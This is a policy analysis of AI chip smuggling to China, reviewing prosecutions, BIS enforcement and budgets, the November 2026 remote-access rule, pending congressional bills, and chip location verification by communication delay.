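Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would end up with the machines. The government valued the servers at $390 million and said they had gone on to Malaysia, but it did not know whether they had stayed there. Singapore prosecutes this as fraud on the supplier because it does not directly enforce American export controls. A conviction would therefore establish that the men lied, but not necessarily that the servers reached China.

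On 24 August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including employees of Super Micro, over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. 74 of the servers allegedly entered China. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan, surnamed Zhang, the "central figure". This was the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports. Checking customers more carefully offers limited protection if the organiser works for the chip's designer.

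### An order that the checks stopped

The $170 million Thai case shows that checks can work. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, from a Californian hardware company on behalf of a Thai business. He certified that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

The seller then scheduled a compliance review, and English asked it to add his two associates to the emails. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged*, the seller noticed that one associate's company was Chinese and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai business was on the list. After that, the chip's manufacturer tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale never went through.

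This review succeeded because somebody looked beyond the immediate customer and, in good part, because the buyers were clumsy. Soon afterwards, in April 2024, English allegedly tried to order 500 more servers from the same seller in the name of a second Thai company, but that attempt also failed. Prosecutors charged English, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly in March 2026, almost two years later.

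### Adding up the cases

| Case | Goods involved | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | $2.5 billion bought, of which $510 million allegedly diverted in spring 2025 | Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026; Liaw denies the charges; Chang at large |
| EarthMade, Los Angeles | More than $300 million | Lui arrested in October 2026 |
| Thai buyers, Atlanta | $170 million order, never completed | Three people charged in March 2026 |
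| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | At least $160 million, including attempts | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025; Yuan and Gong charged |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s shipped, two shipments stopped | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | 205 H100s | Two people charged in August 2025 |
| Singapore | $390 million | Three people charged with fraud in February 2025 |
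| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 servers, 74 allegedly in China | Nine people charged in August 2026 |

Some of the older cases may have progressed since these steps. EconoTimes reviewed five American prosecutions in December 2026 and reported judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but did not say in which cases.

The five totals add up to about $3.5 billion, but this sum is not an estimate of smuggling, because the Thai order never shipped, the Gatekeeper total includes attempts, and the $2.5 billion covers everything Company-1 bought. The Singapore and New York cases might also count some of the same servers, since Super Micro reportedly supplied some of those in the Singapore case and the New York indictment does not name Company-1.

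A more careful total includes only the amounts that prosecutors say were actually smuggled, which are $510 million in the Super Micro case and $300 million in Lui's. The dates differ, so the two amounts should not overlap. At the prices in each case, they would have bought about 25,000 chips, roughly a twentieth of Epoch's median estimate for 2024 and 2025. No court has yet confirmed either amount.

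Even so, if the Super Micro allegation is true, one buyer sent about 16,000 chips to China in about three weeks. That is roughly three times Grunewald and Aird's 2023 median estimate for all of 2025.

### How the cases compare with the routes modelled in 2023

The smaller American cases resemble the shell-company route that Grunewald and Aird describe, except that ALX, Janford and Hao Global bought the chips inside the United States and left the export for later.

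Company-1 looks more like one of the modelled cloud fronts, but if prosecutors are right, most of its data-centre capacity did not exist. The modelled route needed a real cloud business that could survive an inspection, whereas Company-1 allegedly relied on insiders at the seller and a warehouse of replicas. The Taiwanese charges also involve insiders. Both modelled routes assume that the buyer deceives the seller, so neither captures the risk from insiders well.

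Grunewald and Fist later assumed that cloud fronts probably did not operate on a large scale in 2024. Proof in the Super Micro case that Company-1 diverted most of what it bought that year would count against this assumption, but prosecutors have so far given a figure only for the diversions of spring 2025.

### What prosecutions can prove

A conviction or guilty plea is good evidence that a method worked, or that somebody seriously tried it. Convictions also set a minimum for the amount of smuggling if the court establishes that the goods reached China. For this reason, Epoch AI leaves known failures out of its database of diversions, so the Thai order isn't in its total.

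The prosecuted cases are not a representative sample, because American prosecutors find it easiest to act when a suspect lives in the United States, a payment passes through an American bank or a server leaves an American warehouse. Liaw and Sun were in California when the FBI arrested them, while Chang remains out of reach. A Malaysian company that buys from a Taiwanese factory and sells to a Chinese broker is much harder to prosecute in an American court. None of the diversions that C4ADS found in trade data came from a prosecution. Court cases probably also over-represent careless smugglers, such as those who discussed their plans in a group chat called "GPU Partnership".

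The number of cases has risen sharply since the middle of 2025, but this is weak evidence that smuggling rose at the same time. Many of the new cases are about older conduct. Prosecutors brought charges in 2026 over Lui's alleged exports and the Thai orders, both of which date from 2023 and 2024. More investigators or more tips from companies would also produce more charges, even if smuggling stayed the same. Random inspections would be a better guide to the trend. If inspectors chose buyers at random each year and tested whether their servers were real and running, a rising share of missing machines would suggest more smuggling.

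## Have enforcement and the rules become stronger since the article?

BIS has more money and more agents than it had when Grunewald wrote, though it started from very little. In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist put its annual budget at $191 million. Six export control officers covered East, South and Southeast Asia, and as of May 2024 the bureau reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers. Its enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms even as Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the 2022 chip controls gave it new rules to enforce. Grunewald and Fist estimated that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made more than twice what BIS spends on enforcement in a year.

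The White House asked for $313 million for BIS for fiscal 2026, an increase of $122 million. BIS received $44 million more, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). That is a 23 per cent rise, about a third of the increase requested. BIS then began hiring, mainly agents and overseas officers. For fiscal 2027 it has asked for a further $215 million, which would more than double the enforcement team.

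BIS has also imposed large penalties. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which builds equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum and the second-highest penalty in the bureau's history. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, accepted combined penalties of $140 million in July 2025. BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" that one customer was an alias of a blacklisted Chinese military university. A Senate subcommittee urged BIS in December 2024 to take this harder line with companies that ignore warning signs.

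Neither case involved AI chips, however. Applied Materials and Cadence are large American companies that will still exist when their fines are due. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports, from an interview with Grunewald, that the shell companies that resell GPUs disappear. Big fines can therefore scare server makers into checking their customers, but they have little effect on the resellers.

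### Rule changes up to the summer of 2026

When the article appeared in March 2025, a much stricter system was due to start within weeks. BIS had published the AI Diffusion Rule that January, in the last days of the Biden administration. Under its three tiers, close allies could buy AI chips freely, while other countries would need licences. BIS would normally grant them for a large middle group, including Malaysia and Singapore, and refuse them for China and similar countries. An official would then have seen each large order from a Malaysian buyer before the chips left. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The withdrawal made smuggling no easier, but it left the gap that the rule would have narrowed open for another eighteen months.

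In April 2025, the US gave Chinese companies more reason to smuggle by restricting the H20, the best Nvidia chip they could buy legally. That summer, the administration agreed to allow H20 sales again under license, which reduced the need for smuggling but did not make it harder.

In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. Smugglers who already mislabel servers on customs forms are unlikely to apply for one. The rule gives Malaysian officers grounds to stop a shipment without a permit, but only if they know what is in it.

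In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business at least half owned by them. The rule was aimed at diversion, since without it a blacklisted company can buy through a new subsidiary that isn't on the blacklist. Less than two months later, BIS suspended the rule as part of trade negotiations with China and moved its start to 10 November 2026. The rule was therefore not in effect for most of the period since the article.

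The January 2026 H200 policy loosened export controls further than the H20 reversal had. BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exporters that meet conditions on security, testing and production. A Chinese company that can buy H200s legally has less reason to pay a smuggler for H100s. But smugglers had already moved on to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained banned. Nvidia also seems to have stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

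In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that, under the 2023 rules, a company headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips even when it buys them through a subsidiary abroad. The guidance did not change the law. Exporters had some reason to be unsure of the rules, because BIS had announced the end of the Diffusion Rule without deleting it from the regulations. Miller & Chevalier also found that BIS was processing licence applications more slowly than before.

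### The November 2026 rule

The largest change came on 19 November 2026, when an interim final rule covering both diversion and remote rental took effect. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. This is very unusual for a BIS rule and a sign of how far the bureau had lost control of its own policy area.

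Until then, renting was legal under BIS's own guidance. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a BIS opinion of January 2009 treated computing over the internet as a service outside the export rules, and that BIS confirmed this in 2014. Both decisions came before Chinese companies were training language models in Johor.

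The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the same measure the 2022 rule used for its limit of 4,800. An A100 scores 4,992, so the threshold is about 2,400 A100s, or roughly 800 H100s. A cluster of that size can serve many users or train a modest model, but the leading developers train on tens of thousands of chips.

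BIS adds together data centres that are linked to work as one, so an operator cannot split a large cluster into small ones on paper. A Chinese developer could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected companies. That would work much better for running finished models than for training, which needs closely linked chips.

A data centre that switches to Chinese customers after buying its chips needs a licence too. Centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks.

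The second part bears more directly on smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these countries as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement closes much of the gap left by the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule. Several of the prosecuted schemes relied on declaring a destination in Southeast Asia that needed no licence. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, though the exemption depends on monthly reports, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The exemption may still attract smugglers, since some of the alleged fronts were American companies. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter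 licensing.

Both parts make smuggling harder, but the limit on rental also increases the incentive to smuggle. A developer that loses its rented cluster in Malaysia may look for physical chips instead. It may also keep renting through a company that hides its Chinese parent, and a false customer name in a cloud contract is harder to notice than a missing server. Suppliers must investigate their customers' ownership, but the licence requirement still depends on what the supplier knows. BIS has to judge many more licence applications with a staff that was already slow.

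### The bills in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee sent the Chip Security Act to the full House on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Some accounts wrongly say that Congress passed the bill that month. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the bill's new urgency to the indictment of Super Micro's co-founder a week before the committee acted. The budget office expects the bill to cost the government about $12 million up to 2031.

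By December its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had lobbied to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report of 3 December that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the plan for the first time. According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed. None of this was law on 4 December.

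The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would forbid sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restrict remote rental. The remaining part, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking machines. Huang, who had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

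Two more bills address the problem but are not in the package. Senators introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025 to reward people who report violations. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would add control over cloud rental to the export statute. The November rule already provides part of that control, but a later administration could undo a rule much more easily than a statute.

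### How a chip can show where it is

The best-known proposal for implementing the Chip Security Act uses the time a chip takes to reply to a message. Modern GPUs hold a secret cryptographic key that can prove their identity. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so a chip that replies after *t* milliseconds is at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 4 milliseconds from a chip that should be just over the border in Johor, the chip is within 600 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

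GPS would be a poor substitute because its signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. The delay method also does not reveal an exact address or any of the customer's data. It would have caught the dummy servers in the Super Micro case at once, since a replica has no key to sign with.

The method can only prove that a chip is near a landmark. A slow reply may come from a distant chip or a congested network, and no reply may mean theft, a power cut or a firewall, so someone still has to visit the site. In northern Vietnam, less than 200 kilometres from China, the landmark would have to be very close to the data centre to rule out a move across the border. The method fails if a smuggler copies a chip's key onto another machine. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, so it doesn't address remote rental, and it doesn't switch off a chip that has already reached Shenzhen.

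Cost is a weak objection. Grunewald's colleagues at IAPS estimated that the software update might cost less than $1 million. They also estimated that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips in China came to $2.4 billion in one recent quarter.

Industry groups have focused on feasibility and trust. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's technical staff told him privately, though never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

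Nvidia has since settled most of that argument itself. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced a new requirement. Cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must install its free Fleet Intelligence software, which uses communication delay and other data to judge whether chips are where they should be. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. The requirement also wouldn't cover a reseller that claims not to be a cloud company.

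The worry about trust is harder to dismiss, because foreign customers may not want chips that report to an American company. The Chinese authorities have already questioned Nvidia about hidden controls. If enough buyers turned to Huawei, the United States would lose the sales and the leverage. For now Huawei's chips are well behind in quality and supply, so few buyers outside China have a good alternative.

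Even if the Chip Security Act becomes law, it may not bring in this method. Rehman (2026), who says she is not an expert, quotes the committee's text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Under that text, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would be enough. She objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can prepare for them. The Super Micro case supports her objection, since the suspects allegedly had time to set up a warehouse of replicas.

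### What became of the 2025 recommendations

Grunewald and Fist ended their June 2025 paper with six recommendations. Three of them develop requests that IAPS had made to the White House that March. None of the six has been fully carried out.

| Recommendation, June 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip companies and distributors check buyers much more thoroughly and report to BIS on how they do it | Partly adopted: the November rule demands checks on customers' ownership, and Nvidia is setting up a national security team |
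| Sellers notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership | Partly adopted: licences for five risky countries, with monthly reports on exempt American buyers |
| Chip designers add location verification in software | Partly adopted: Nvidia requires it of some foreign cloud companies; the Chip Security Act is pending |
| Intelligence agencies gather and share information on smuggling | Proposed in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 |
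| Congress rewards whistleblowers and lets private people sue violators | Whistleblower bill introduced in April 2025, but left out of the defence package |
| Congress raises BIS's budget to $313 million | Partly adopted: $44 million more instead of $122 million |

Most of the progress dates from the last three weeks of November 2026, too recently to have affected any estimate of smuggling.

The lack of a whistleblower programme weakens enforcement. A reward would give the warehouse worker who sticks labels on dummy servers a reason to call BIS, which paperwork at the point of sale cannot do. Grunewald and Fist modelled their proposal on a US Securities and Exchange Commission scheme that has helped to collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011, so a similar programme for chip smuggling would probably pay for itself.

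### Is stricter enforcement the wrong priority?

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that the controls would disappoint even if fewer chips got past them. Developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and designs, which need no extra chips, and this is how DeepSeek competed with American companies. Countries also gain from using small, cheap models across the economy, so having the most powerful model matters less. The commentary predicts that brokers will keep appearing to smuggle chips as long as demand is this high.

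It recommends several layers of control, coordinated with allies, instead of a single chokepoint: limits on the computing power available for training, restrictions on who may use advanced models and how much, and identity checks on cloud customers.

The argument from efficiency is weakened by the fact that both sides can use efficient methods. An American developer can adopt DeepSeek's published methods and run them on many more chips, so the side with more hardware keeps its advantage. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. Chinese developers' choices also suggest that chips still matter to them, since only two of the 22 notable models that Grunewald and Fist counted had used Chinese hardware. That count stops in early 2025, though, and it will become weaker evidence if China triples its production of AI chips, as it reportedly plans to.

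The layered approach also needs the enforcement it is supposed to replace. A cloud company in Malaysia can check who its customers are, and a regulator can cap what the company rents to them, but these measures don't affect smuggled GPUs in Shenzhen.

Chatham House's complaint about inconsistency is more convincing. In the spring of 2026 the administration was licensing H200s for China while Congress worked on a bill to track them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location verification makes sense only if the American government "cares about restricting China's chip access", and he doubted that it would for much longer. The November rule and the defence package suggest that it still does, but the Diffusion Rule and the Affiliates Rule looked just as firm when BIS published them.
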